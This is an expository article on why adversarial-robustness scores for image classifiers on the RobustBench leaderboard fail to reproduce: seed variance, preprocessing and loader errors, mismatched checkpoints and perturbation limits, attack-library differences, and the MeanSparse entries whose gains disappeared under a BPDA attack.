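The choice of test images is unlikely to explain a ratio above about 2. Depending on this ratio, the same two leaderboard scores can therefore be anything from almost no evidence of a real difference to good evidence of one.

The leaderboard's records contain only totals, so a reader cannot work out b and c from them. Someone with both checkpoints can run AutoAttack on each and save the result for every image. This would be especially useful where scores are close. The models ranked 41st to 44th, for example, all score between 57.58% and 57.71%, a range of 13 images. A paired comparison still assumes that the attack works equally well on both models. If it is weaker against one of them, a convincing ratio may reflect only that difference in the attack's strength.

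### A repeatable error in ImageNet-C

A score can be repeatable and still be wrong. RobustBench also ranks models on "common corruptions", such as noise, blur and fog, which degrade an image without an attacker. For ImageNet, the score is the average accuracy on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Without an attack there are no random choices, so every run of the same code should give the same score.

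Until May 2022, the RobustBench code enlarged each ImageNet-C image to 256 × 256 pixels and then kept only the central 224 × 224. This is common preparation for ImageNet photographs, but the ImageNet-C images were already 224 × 224. The resizing and cropping removed about 23% of each image's area and magnified the rest, which also altered the fine detail of the corruption.

Croce and colleagues removed the step and reported that the top two entries had changed places. A copy of their guide at Ecosyste.ms links the correction to issue 59 on the project's GitHub page. The announcement does not include the scores before and after, so the size of the error is unclear, but its effects on the two models must have differed by more than the gap between their scores.

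An outsider who re-ran either model with the old code would have got the same wrong score, because the error was in the shared test code. A comparison with the authors' own evaluation could have revealed the error only if the authors had prepared the images differently.

### Two limits in one table

Seven of the 99 rows in the main CIFAR-10 table use a perturbation limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314). They rank 35th, 63rd, 66th, 67th, 68th, 86th and 94th. At least one row in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 is also marked as using 0.031. According to the AutoAttack documentation, the tests used the limits from the original papers.

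The smaller limit allows the attacker about 1% less perturbation. The model in 68th place falls from 88.22% clean accuracy to 52.86% robust accuracy, a loss of about 4.4 points for each 1/255 of perturbation. The limits differ by about 0.095/255, so the full limit might lower the model's robust accuracy by roughly another 0.4 points. That would put it below the 69th-ranked model, which has 52.84% at the full limit. This estimate assumes that accuracy falls at a steady rate as the limit grows, which is only approximately true.

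Anyone who attacks one of these seven checkpoints with the software's usual limit of 8/255 should expect a slightly lower score than the one in the table, even with the correct file.

### The same attack in different libraries

RobustBench avoids one large source of variation by running the same AutoAttack code on every model. Researchers who use another library may get a different result from an attack with the same name. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. It tested them all on five CIFAR-10 models, then ran a selection on four ImageNet models.

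Every attack had the same budget of 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute gradients. The result was the best adversarial example found within that budget, whereas many libraries return the last one, which may be worse.

To compare attacks, they recorded the smallest successful change for each image and plotted robust accuracy against the perturbation limit. A stronger attack makes this curve fall faster and leaves a smaller area under it. They also built a reference curve from the best result that any attack achieved on each image. With ρ for clean accuracy, ε₀ for the limit at which the reference curve reaches zero, A for the area under the attack's curve and A* for the area under the reference curve, the score is

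> optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 100% if it matches the reference on every image and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀. The published figures are averages over several models.

APGD, the basis of the first two attacks in AutoAttack, scored very differently depending on the implementation. For CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, which limits the sum of all the changes, the original code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of random restarts, which was five by default in ART and one in the original. The extra restarts used up the budget before the attack could try smaller changes. Under the ℓ∞ norm, which RobustBench uses in its main table, the original scored 97.5% and the ART version 77.5%.

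On ImageNet, the original code did worse than the version in the AdvLib library, scoring 36.2% under the ℓ2 norm and 39.1% under ℓ∞, compared with 95.9% and 97% for AdvLib. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss.

Some of the problems were programming errors. One library's version of the DeepFool attack crashed on certain class labels, and another attack crashed if its starting points did not already fool the model. Another failure was harder to notice because it didn't cause a crash. With no limit on how much an image can be changed, any working attack should fool the model on every image, but one implementation of the Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on only 42.9% of them under ℓ∞.

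These results partly measure default settings and the fixed budget. Five restarts hurt ART's APGD because they used up a limited number of passes, but they could help a tester with more time. Optimality also covers many perturbation limits at once, so a drop from 97.5% to 77.5% does not mean that robust accuracy at 8/255 would be 20 points too high. Still, Cinà and colleagues were right to advise in 2025 that testers check an implementation before relying on it, because a small difference in restarts or loss can make a model look much more robust than it is.

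### What a discrepancy can reveal

Clean accuracy is the best place to start because it takes little computing time and doesn't depend on the attack. For a deterministic CIFAR-10 model, it should match the published figure almost exactly. If it doesn't, the likely causes are a different checkpoint or a loading error.

If clean accuracy matches, the next step is to compare robust accuracy under the same attack. A full run may take half a day, but a shorter test can catch large errors. For one analysis, Croce and colleagues used only targeted APGD-DLR, with three target classes and 20 steps for each. The results differed from those of the full evaluation by less than 0.5 points on average.

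The robust accuracy claimed for the MeanSparse update submitted in August 2024 was 0.70 points above the leaderboard's AutoAttack figure for the same architecture. On the 10,000-image test set, that difference is 70 images, almost 40 times the largest standard deviation between seeds. If both figures come from standard AutoAttack on the full set, the two runs almost certainly used different checkpoint files or different loader code.

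The model by Rice and colleagues has a larger gap, 4.58 points. Even if the original figure came from a random sample of 1,000 images, the gap would be about three standard errors. A stronger attack or a different checkpoint is therefore a much better explanation than sampling error.

The table lists how many percentage points of a gap each source can explain. The first seven rows cover ordinary variation and small differences in test settings. If none of these accounts for a gap, the two scores probably come from different models or from attacks of different strength, as in the last two rows.

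| Source of the difference | Size of the effect | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds in AutoAttack | About 0.05 between two runs | Same deterministic model, code and images |
| Adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack | 0.01 to 0.13 lower | Eleven rows of the main CIFAR-10 table |
| PyTorch and torchvision versions | Up to 0.16 in clean accuracy | ImageNet |
| Limit of 0.031 instead of 8/255 | Roughly 0.4 higher | Seven rows of the main CIFAR-10 table |
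| Shortened attack | Less than 0.5 on average | Three target classes, 20 steps each |
| Random components in the model | Standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.85 | Defences that RobustBench excludes |
| Different test images | Standard error of 0.44 for 10,000 images, 0.69 for 5,000 and up to 1.6 for 1,000 | New samples or subsets, but not re-runs on the same images |
| Running only one of AutoAttack's four attacks | Up to 89 higher | Worst case for APGD-CE in the tests by Croce and Hein |
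| Faulty attack implementation | About 36 in attack success rate | One reimplemented attack in DeepSec |

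## How a checkpoint comes to differ from the code published with it

If two groups run the same attack on the same leaderboard entry and their scores differ by more than random seeds and test settings can explain, they have probably tested different models, even if both used the authors' own release. Authors can upload weights from the wrong point in training, and loader code can build a slightly different network around the right weights. The file or the code can also change after publication. Most of these mistakes change clean accuracy, which makes them easy to detect, but some change only robust accuracy.

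### Weights from the wrong moment of training

Most leaderboard entries come from adversarial training, which trains the network to classify images correctly after an attack has altered them to fool it. Robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through training and then falls, while the network keeps improving on its training images. The Rice2020Overfitting model comes from a paper about this problem. Early stopping remedies it by keeping the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images instead of the last one.

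Training scripts often save both the best checkpoint and the last one. If the authors upload the last one by mistake, it has the right architecture and loads without an error. Its clean accuracy may even be slightly higher than the best checkpoint's, because clean accuracy often keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked. The main symptom is that robust accuracy under the same attack is lower than reported, sometimes by several points.

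Some groups release a moving average of the weights instead of the weights themselves. After each training step, the program updates the average:

> average ← τ · average + (1 − τ) · current weights

If the decay rate τ is 0.999, an exponential moving average of the weights mostly reflects the last few thousand training steps. Averaging smooths out random changes between steps and often improves accuracy. The averaged and raw weights fit the same network, so the code can load either set without an error.

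RobustBench lists one network by Huang and colleagues both with and without a moving average of its weights. The averaged weights reach 91.23% clean accuracy and 62.54% robust accuracy, while the raw weights reach 90.56% and 61.56%. If someone loaded the raw weights by mistake, the network would classify 67 fewer clean images correctly and 98 fewer under attack. The gap in robust accuracy is more than 50 times the largest standard deviation between AutoAttack seeds.

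### A changed activation or layer

An activation function, which transforms the values passing between layers, often has no learned weights, so a checkpoint may not record which one was used. Two common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and SiLU, which multiplies each value x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). ReLU turns 1 into 1 and −1 into 0, while SiLU turns them into about 0.73 and −0.27. A checkpoint trained with one loads successfully into a network built with the other, but the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. Clean accuracy can drop slightly or fall to chance.

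RobustBench's release notes, *Releases*, record a confirmed case in which the loader code for the CIFAR-100 version of Rice2020Overfitting left out a small difference in how one type of block processes its input. The weights still fit the code, but the program computed a different function from the one the authors had trained. The maintainers added the CIFAR-100 leaderboard on 5 May 2021 and corrected the block two days later, in the same release that fixed the missing rescaling in Hendrycks2019Using. The notes don't give scores from before and after the fix, so the size of the effect is unknown.

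A typing error can also misstate a model's architecture, and the result can be more obvious. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, describes such an error in the documentation of Parakeet, NVIDIA's speech-recognition model. The configuration named the class EncDecCTCModel instead of EncDecRNNTModel. The model had about 15,000 downloads a month, and users spent considerable effort working out why it would not load properly.

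### Loading that skips mismatched weights

A PyTorch checkpoint stores each block of weights under a name. By default, PyTorch's loading function stops with an error if the names in the file differ from those in the network. With the option `strict=False`, it copies the weights whose names match and leaves the rest of the network as it was, usually at random starting values.

Tolerant loading, which skips parameters whose names don't match, is useful when a researcher deliberately adds a new layer to a trained network, but risky when the names differ by accident. For example, PyTorch's standard wrapper for training on several graphics processors puts `module.` in front of every name. If the loader code doesn't remove this prefix, no names match and the whole network is left untrained. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, is then about 10%. If only a minor component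 is skipped, the drop in accuracy can be much smaller and harder to notice.

PyTorch's `load_state_dict` returns a list of missing and unexpected names, which users can easily misread. In the PyTorch forum thread *Load_state_dict with strict=False returns IncompatibleKeys tuple*, a user describes mistaking this list for an error even though the weights had loaded correctly. Seeing what looks like a warning after successful loads makes it easier to ignore the same message after a failed one.

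Tolerant loading can also be a default that users never chose. *Change strict_load of EMAHook to False by default* (Mashiro and Zhou) made it the default for moving-average weights in the training library MMEngine, which no longer requires all the names to match unless the user turns that requirement on.

Authors can help by reporting the result of the check. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), a paper on auditing language-model architectures, states that its released model loads with "0 missing and 0 unexpected tensors", meaning that the tensor names in the checkpoint exactly matched those in the code. An earlier draft reported that four of the group's own public checkpoints failed to load. The names can all match even if the activation function has changed, because that function has no weights.

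### The Random Projection Filters discussion

Random Projection Filters is a defence that replaces some of a network's learned filters with random ones. In the GitHub discussion *EOT attack can break through this method*, a user reported downloading the pretrained models, running the published evaluation code and getting about 40% robust accuracy under two attacks, for which the paper had reported 69.48% and 66.49%. The developer replied that the unmodified code and the released checkpoints reproduce the paper's results, and asked for the evaluation log.

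The developer later replied that clean accuracy was about 10%, which suggested that the pretrained weights had not loaded. The user did not confirm this. The developer also pointed out that an ordinary network without the random filters needs its own training, so the user may have tried to load the defence's weights into a different architecture.

A failure to load the checkpoint cannot explain the original 40% result. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a network that classifies only 10% of unaltered images correctly cannot reach 40% under attack. The two figures must come from different runs, and no one in the discussion explains the 40%.

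The person who opened the discussion instead reported that ordinary PGD gave the expected 60% robust accuracy, but an attack that averages over the defence's random draws lowered it to 42%. That drop could occur even with the right file and code, because the first attack was too weak. The discussion therefore contains three cases of robust accuracy far below the published figures: a probable loading failure, a result nobody could reproduce and a re-evaluation with a stronger attack.

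### Batch normalisation in the wrong mode

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the values inside the network on a similar scale. Each layer computes

> y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

where γ and β are learned weights and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In evaluation mode, μ and σ² are an average and a variance stored in the checkpoint. In training mode, the layer calculates them afresh from whatever images are in the current batch.

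In an invented example, a batch-normalization layer receives a value of 1.0 and has a stored average of 0.4 and a stored standard deviation of 0.3. In evaluation mode, the layer computes (1.0 − 0.4)/0.3 = 2 before applying γ and β. In training mode, it uses the current batch's statistics instead, so if the batch has an average of 0.7 and the same standard deviation, it computes (1.0 − 0.7)/0.3 = 1. A network left in training mode can therefore classify the same image differently depending on the other images in its batch.

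Leaving batch normalization in training mode disrupts AutoAttack, because the batches change as images drop out between attacks. An image may appear to survive or fail because the other images in its batch have changed. In PyTorch, each pass in training mode normally updates the stored averages, so testing alters the model. The most useful symptom is that clean accuracy changes with the batch size or the order of the images.

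The mode also matters when training code creates adversarial examples. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares two published set-ups. The TRADES set-up, for a widely used training method of that name, used evaluation mode, while Rice and colleagues used training mode. The set-ups also differed in the random starting points for PGD and in weight decay, which discourages large weights (2 × 10⁻⁴ for TRADES and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for Rice and colleagues). Together, these small differences could shift robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5 points.

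A changed default in the training code could make a new checkpoint much better or worse than the released one, and only retraining would reveal the mismatch.

### Input normalisation and the size of the attack

If loader code omits a normalisation step or applies it twice, the network receives inputs on a different scale from the one it was trained on. The loader for Rice2020Overfitting subtracts 0.4914 from each red value and divides by 0.2471, which changes the raw range of 0 to 1 to about −2.0 to 2.1. Applying the step twice would give a range of about −10.0 to 6.3. Either mistake usually lowers clean accuracy sharply, as in the Hendrycks2019Using case.

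Clean accuracy gives no warning if the network is right but the attack applies its limit to normalised values. To convert a change in a normalised value back to the raw scale, multiply it by the number used for division. For this model, an intended limit of 8/255 becomes:

| Colour | Divisor | Actual limit on raw values |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.2471 | 1.98/255 |
| Green | 0.2435 | 1.95/255 |
| Blue | 0.2616 | 2.09/255 |

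The attacker therefore has only about a quarter of the intended limit. At the full limit, AutoAttack lowers this model's accuracy from 85.34% on clean inputs to 53.42%, or about 4 points for each 1/255. If accuracy fell at a steady rate, a limit of 2/255 would leave about 77%, more than 3 points above the top entry in the main table, even though the checkpoint and its clean accuracy were correct.

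The same confusion can make robust accuracy too low. Many attack programs clip altered pixel values to the range 0 to 1, which is correct for raw images. On normalised images, a black pixel's red value of about −2.0 would become 0, which corresponds to a raw value of 0.4914. That is a change of 125/255, almost 16 times the limit. Because the attack would exceed the limit, the measured robust accuracy would no longer be an upper bound under the stated threat model.

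Putting normalisation inside the network, as the Rice2020Overfitting loader does, avoids both problems. Random Projection Filters did this because the attack library used in its evaluation assumes unnormalised images. The remaining danger is that a tester's data-loading code also normalises the images, so they are normalised twice.

### Conversion between JAX and PyTorch

Researchers sometimes train a network in JAX, a numerical library from Google, and release a converted version for PyTorch. The conversion program has to rearrange the weights of each convolution, the main operation in most image classifiers, because PyTorch stores them with the output channels first and JAX code usually puts those channels last. For example, a layer of 3 × 3 filters with 16 input and 160 output channels has the shape 160 × 16 × 3 × 3 in PyTorch and typically 3 × 3 × 16 × 160 in JAX.

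Many mistakes in rearranging the weights stop the program because the shapes do not fit. But if a layer has 160 input channels and 160 output channels, the program can swap the two without changing the shape. The file then loads normally, but the network gives poor results.

Smaller differences can come from padding, the zeros that a convolution adds around the edges of an image. When a 3 × 3 convolution halves the resolution of an image with an even width, a common JAX setting adds zeros on only one side, while the usual PyTorch setting adds them on both. This shifts the filter positions in one framework by one pixel relative to the other. A converted network may lose only some of its accuracy, so the fault is harder to recognise than random weights would be.

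Google's AI laboratory DeepMind appears to have converted its best robust models successfully. It released them in both formats, with one set of scores for the two. For all eight of these models in the main RobustBench table, the clean accuracy and the AutoAttack robust accuracy match DeepMind's figures to two decimal places. For example, both sources list a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra data at 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.88% robust accuracy.

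The matching robust accuracies are weaker evidence than they look, because some of the figures probably come from a single run. Random seeds usually change an AutoAttack score by an image or two, so eight exact matches would be very unlikely if DeepMind and the maintainers had each run every evaluation separately. The four-seed test described earlier is better evidence. In that test, the PyTorch version of DeepMind's WideResNet-28-10 came within 0.02 points of its published score on average. This confirms the PyTorch file's score, but the JAX file would need its own test.

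### Files and code that change after release

To use a model from the Model Zoo, a user types its ID and the software downloads the file. Croce and colleagues give the ID, the dataset and the threat model as separate inputs, and all three are needed to identify a model. The ID Rice2020Overfitting, for example, refers to a WideResNet-34-20 for CIFAR-10 but to a PreActResNet, a different type of network, for CIFAR-100, so a citation that gives only the ID is ambiguous.

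Even with all three inputs, the checkpoint file can change. Google Drive lets an owner upload a new version of a file without changing its link. Someone who downloaded the old version may keep using their local copy, while a colleague with the same code downloads the new one.

Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens to robust image classifiers. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing trained models. Weight files accounted for 40.87% of all file changes, and about a third of the models had such changes. Only 6.64% of the models had a version number in their names.

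By one estimate, model names reflect just 0.66% of weight changes. That figure is rough because it comes from dividing the number of models with a version in their names by the number of weight changes, without matching one to the other. It is still clear that names rarely reflect weight changes. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) counts 137,669 edits to weight files such as `pytorch_model.bin`. Hugging Face keeps earlier versions, which users can request by identifier, but a download without one normally gets the latest.

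Code and weights also come to differ because authors often keep them on different sites. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) studied 325 families of pre-trained language models with weights on Hugging Face and code on GitHub. Changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after an average of 15.82 days. In the most common pattern, which covered 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites overlapped little, and one site often became inactive while work continued on the other.

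The Hugging Face files for one Indonesian language model stayed unchanged from late June to 22 September 2020, while the developer corrected model names on GitHub, changed the base model in the code and added a training script. Only a few of these updates later reached Hugging Face. The study compares only when changes happened, so it cannot show how many released models behaved differently from their code.

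### Clean accuracy as an identity test

Checking clean accuracy before robust accuracy can save a lot of computing. The clean check takes one forward pass for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Rice2020Overfitting still classifies 5,342 of those images correctly after AutoAttack, and Square Attack alone uses 5,000 queries on each of them, for a total of 26.7 million forward passes.

The result also barely changes between runs of the same model, so a gap as large as the one between Huang and colleagues' two versions, 67 images, usually comes from different weights, a different architecture or different preparation of the images.

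A match is much weaker evidence. The main RobustBench table contains two pairs of models with the same clean accuracy and the same listed architecture, but very different robustness:

| Architecture | Ranks | Clean accuracy of both | AutoAttack robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 19 and 54 | 87.50% | 63.44% and 56.29% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 39 and 72 | 85.32% | 58.04% and 51.12% |

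Swapping the files within either pair might go unnoticed in a test of clean accuracy, although robust accuracy would change by about 7 points. Two checkpoints from the same training run are even more likely to have similar clean accuracy.

Comparing predictions image by image is a stronger test than comparing accuracy. Two models with 85.32% clean accuracy on a 10,000-image test set each make 1,468 mistakes, but different models are very unlikely to misclassify the same 1,468 images. This comparison requires the original authors to publish their predictions. A file hash can show that the weights are identical, but the loader code needs a separate check.

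The causes leave different combinations of symptoms:

| Mismatch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under the same attack |
|---|---|---|
| Last weights instead of best | Similar or slightly higher | Often several points lower |
| Raw weights instead of moving average | 0.67 points lower in one pair | 0.98 points lower in that pair |
| Changed activation or layer | Slightly lower to near chance | Usually lower |
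| Tolerant loading | About 10% on CIFAR-10 if nothing loads | No higher than clean accuracy |
| Batch normalisation in training mode | Varies with the batch | Varies with the batch |
| Input normalisation missing or applied twice | Usually much lower | Usually much lower |
| Attack limit applied to normalised values | Unchanged | Much too high, or too low if the attack clips to 0–1 |
| Faulty conversion | Slightly lower to near chance | Usually lower |
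| File replaced at the same address | Depends on the new file | Depends on the new file |

### Discrepancies in general model collections

Mismatches are easier to find in large model collections unrelated to adversarial attacks. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues, 2022) compared 36 image-classification architectures across the TensorFlow, ONNX, Torchvision and Keras collections. For 12 of the 35 architectures with published ImageNet accuracies, the accuracies of models with the same name differed by more than 0.96 percentage points. The largest gap was 2.62 points, or 1,310 of the 50,000 test images.

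These were the collections' advertised accuracies, which Montes and colleagues did not remeasure. Separate training runs could explain some of the gaps, even if nobody made a mistake. The differences in architecture are harder to explain this way. Torchvision's AlexNet, for example, lacked the original paper's normalisation layers and had 64 filters in its first layer instead of 96.

The ONNX collection offered SqueezeNet 1.1 under the name SqueezeNet 1.0. Montes and colleagues noticed this by counting arithmetic operations; the model's accuracy alone would not have revealed the error. Version 1.1 should need far fewer operations than version 1.0, but the two ONNX models needed the same number, while Torchvision's version 1.0 needed 2.31 times as many.

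A departure from the paper can improve accuracy. The Keras version of ResNet V2 50 had connections that the original paper does not describe. It needed 3.49 billion operations, compared with 4.12 billion for the ONNX version, but its advertised accuracy was slightly higher (76% against 75.81%), so looking only for disappointing scores would not have revealed the difference.

Using the authors' own release avoids errors introduced by rebuilding a model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a comparison of attacks and defences, used the original source code and pretrained models for this reason, after problems with the reimplementations in DeepSec. This does not correct mistakes in the release itself.

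Studies of Hugging Face have found many releases that do not run. *Bolo* (2026) used the platform's official example code to test models with above-average downloads. Many failed, and missing software was a common cause for every type of task. *From Release to Adoption* (2025) counts 37 reported problems with missing model files and 12 with file formats or integrity.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) lists 33 downloaded models for detecting spam text messages and explains why some were excluded. One had no weights file, another had three output classes, which was the wrong number for the test, and a third had weight names that did not match the standard network. These failures were visible because they caused errors. If the loading code had tolerated mismatched names, the third model might have run with partly random weights and scored poorly.

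The number of released models that run but fall short of their published scores is harder to estimate. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 popular models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. About 60% came with no reported score. Of those with usable scores, about 88% did worse in the new tests, which the paper describes as model authors overstating performance.

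Almost none of the models' authors had specified their test data, so Kadasi and colleagues used other datasets from similar subjects. A model can score lower on unfamiliar text, so a lower score doesn't show that the file, the code or the original score was wrong. Their finding that 23% of the models had unclear output labels is more directly relevant. If a model returns only "Label0" or "Label1", a user can load the right weights and still confuse positive with negative.

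A published score also gives little information about retraining. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined 296 model cards, the description pages of models on Hugging Face. Most included evaluation results for the released checkpoint, but none gave the failure rate of new training runs.

### Why confirmed wrong-file cases are rare

There are few publicly confirmed cases of a robustness leaderboard testing the wrong weights file. The RobustBench release notes confirm the two CIFAR-100 loader faults but no wrong file. Some entries are ambiguous. For example, the version 1.1 notes list "Updated results for Sehwag2021Proxy" without the old score, the new score or a reason, so a reader cannot tell whether the weights, the loader code or the evaluation changed.

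The small number of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because an author who discovers a wrong file can replace it without changing its name or link. Unless the leaderboard recorded a hash of the original file or someone kept a copy, nobody can later prove that the file was replaced.

People who get an unexpectedly low score may also suspect their own software or, if they used a stronger attack, attribute the whole drop to the attack. Nobody can settle the MeanSparse discrepancy, for example, without the exact file and loader code behind each score.

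## Leaderboard entries whose scores fell under a later attack

A leaderboard can test the right file with the right code and still publish a score that is too high because the attack was too weak. RobustBench's MeanSparse entries are a recent example. The developers' AutoAttack score for the strongest entry matched the leaderboard's at 75.28%, which would have been a record. A different attack then lowered the score to 73.10%, below that of the original, unmodified network.

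### What MeanSparse does to a finished model

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, describe a way to make a network more robust without training it again. They take a network that has already gone through adversarial training and add a small operator at its activation functions. The values inside the network come in channels, each of which holds the output of one filter. For each channel, the operator needs the average value μ and a threshold T. It then computes

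> output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and output = a otherwise

where a is the incoming value. Suppose a channel has an average of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2. Incoming values of 0.45 and 0.65 both become 0.5, while 0.75 passes through unchanged.

The idea is that small variations around the average matter little for recognising the picture but give an attacker many small quantities to manipulate. Flattening them should therefore weaken attacks with little loss of clean accuracy. In the paper's own measurements, the largest CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.63%.

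The abstract from June 2024 claims records of 72.08% on CIFAR-10, up from 71.07%, and 59.64% on ImageNet, up from 59.56%. The two CIFAR-10 figures are for the same network with and without the operator. On ImageNet, however, the old record belonged to Swin-L, and the new one came from a ConvNeXt-L that had scored 58.48% without the operator.

In August 2024, mrteymoorian submitted five models to RobustBench. Four were new, and the submission presents them as the state of the art for CIFAR-10 (under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The fifth updated a model that then ranked second in the main CIFAR-10 table. The authors had tested all five with AutoAttack, as RobustBench asks.

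### Why ordinary gradients misled AutoAttack

In the example above, any incoming value between 0.3 and 0.7 produces an output of 0.5. The operator's slope is zero in this range, so a gradient-based attack gets no signal that raising the value from 0.65 to 0.71 would make the output jump from 0.5 to 0.71.

This problem is called gradient masking, in which a weakness remains but the gradients no longer point towards it. A later version of *MeanSparse* acknowledges the problem.

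RobustBench's entry rules did not exclude these models, because they require only that gradients are "in general" not zero. Values outside the flat region still pass their gradients on, so an attack on a MeanSparse model has a direction to follow, though a worse one than it could have. Croce and colleagues wrote in their 2021 paper that they knew of no defence based solely on zero gradients that achieved competitive robustness. That may still be true, because MeanSparse models get nearly all their robustness from the adversarial training of the base model, and masking adds only a few points to the measured score.

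A gain of that size is also too small to reliably trigger AutoAttack's warning, which depends on Square Attack. Square Attack is normally much weaker than the gradient-based attacks, so masking that weakens them by two or three points can still leave them much stronger than Square Attack. Neither MeanSparse row in the main table has the warning.

### How substitute gradients work

The lower scores come from backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Croce and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. BPDA uses the real network to compute answers and changes only how gradients are calculated.

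Suppose that a network applies three functions in turn, k, g and h, so that f(x) = h(g(k(x))), and that g is the one with flat regions. With one number at each stage, the chain rule gives the gradient as a product:

> f′(x) = h′(g(k(x))) · g′(k(x)) · k′(x)

If g′ is zero, the whole product is zero, even if the other two factors are informative. The attacker therefore picks a smooth function ĝ that approximates g and uses the slope of ĝ in place of g′. The method is the same for a real network, which has many values at each stage.

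For MeanSparse, the obvious substitute is ĝ(a) = a, because the operator never moves a value by more than T. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so an attacker gets a usable gradient even at an incoming value of 0.65, where the real operator is flat. Raising that value by 0.1 takes it to 0.75, outside the flat region, and the real output goes from 0.5 to 0.75. RobustBench attributes the lower scores to both versions of APGD (AutoAttack's two PGD variants) with BPDA, but does not name the substitute.

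A rough substitute ĝ cannot make a model look weaker than it is, because the attack still runs each altered image through the real network, with the operator in place, and counts a success only if that network gives the wrong answer. A poor ĝ misdirects the search, so the attack finds fewer adversarial examples. Both 75.28% and 73.10% are therefore valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, and 73.10% is the tighter one.

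### Six gains that became losses

The table compares each MeanSparse model on the leaderboards with its base model. The AutoAttack scores in the first two rows come from RobustBench. The Model Zoo tables for the other tests show only best known robust accuracy, so the other rows use the MeanSparse authors' own AutoAttack scores.

| Test | Base model | Base score | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse, best known | Best known minus base |
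|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 = 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ = 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% | −0.41 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ = 4/255 | Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.12% | 58.92% | −0.64 |
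| ImageNet, ℓ∞ = 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 59.64% | 58.22% | −0.26 |

All six entries gain 1.0 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack but lose points when measured by the best known scores. Using those scores also changes the rankings. The MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 would lead the main CIFAR-10 table by AutoAttack score, but it ranks second. The RaWideResNet-70-16 version ranked second when the authors requested their update but seventh in April 2026, three places below its base model.

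The comparison is slightly unfair to MeanSparse. At least in the main table, the base models were tested only with AutoAttack, while the MeanSparse models were also tested with a second attack designed for them. BPDA has nothing to replace in the base models, but a different second attack might lower their scores a little too. In other rows of the main table, adding the MultiTargeted attack lowered scores by at most 0.13 points. That could account for part of the smallest loss in the table, which amounts to 13 ImageNet pictures, but not for a loss of 2.13 points. The evidence against a gain is strong, but the evidence that the operator does harm is weaker for most of these networks, because losses of about half a point are small.

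### The authors' later figures

A later version of *MeanSparse* keeps the claims of 75.28%, 87.28%, 44.78% and 62.12%. It also reports that the operator still improves robustness under the authors' own adaptive attack, which they ran only on a ResNet-18, a far smaller network than any in the table. This result does not show that the operator helps the large networks under a stronger attack, and the leaderboard's best known scores for those networks show no gain.

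The method's code repository, SPIN-UMass' *MeanSparse*, also lists the AutoAttack figures but not the lower ones. Its table includes a CIFAR-10 network that rises from 70.69% to 71.41% and an ImageNet version of RaWideResNet that rises from 48.94% to 52.98%, the largest gain of all. Neither model is on the leaderboards, and RobustBench has no BPDA score for either. Because the other six models' scores fell under that attack, there is little reason to believe these two gains until somebody runs it on them.

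### Which MeanSparse files RobustBench tested

The clean accuracies in the authors' submission and repository do not quite match those on the leaderboards:

| MeanSparse model | Authors' clean accuracy | Listed clean accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.63% | 93.60% | 3 of 10,000 images |
| CIFAR-10 ℓ∞, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 93.24% | 3 of 10,000 images |
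| CIFAR-10 ℓ2, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.49% | 95.51% | 2 of 10,000 images |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.17% | 75.13% | 4 of 10,000 images |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.86% | 78.80% | 3 of 5,000 images |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 77.96% | 77.92% | 2 of 5,000 images |

The ImageNet differences are small enough that software versions alone can produce them. The CIFAR differences are harder to explain that way, because clean accuracy on those datasets should hardly change between runs of the same file. For the base models of the four CIFAR entries, the repository's clean accuracies match RobustBench's exactly, but the authors may have copied them from RobustBench.

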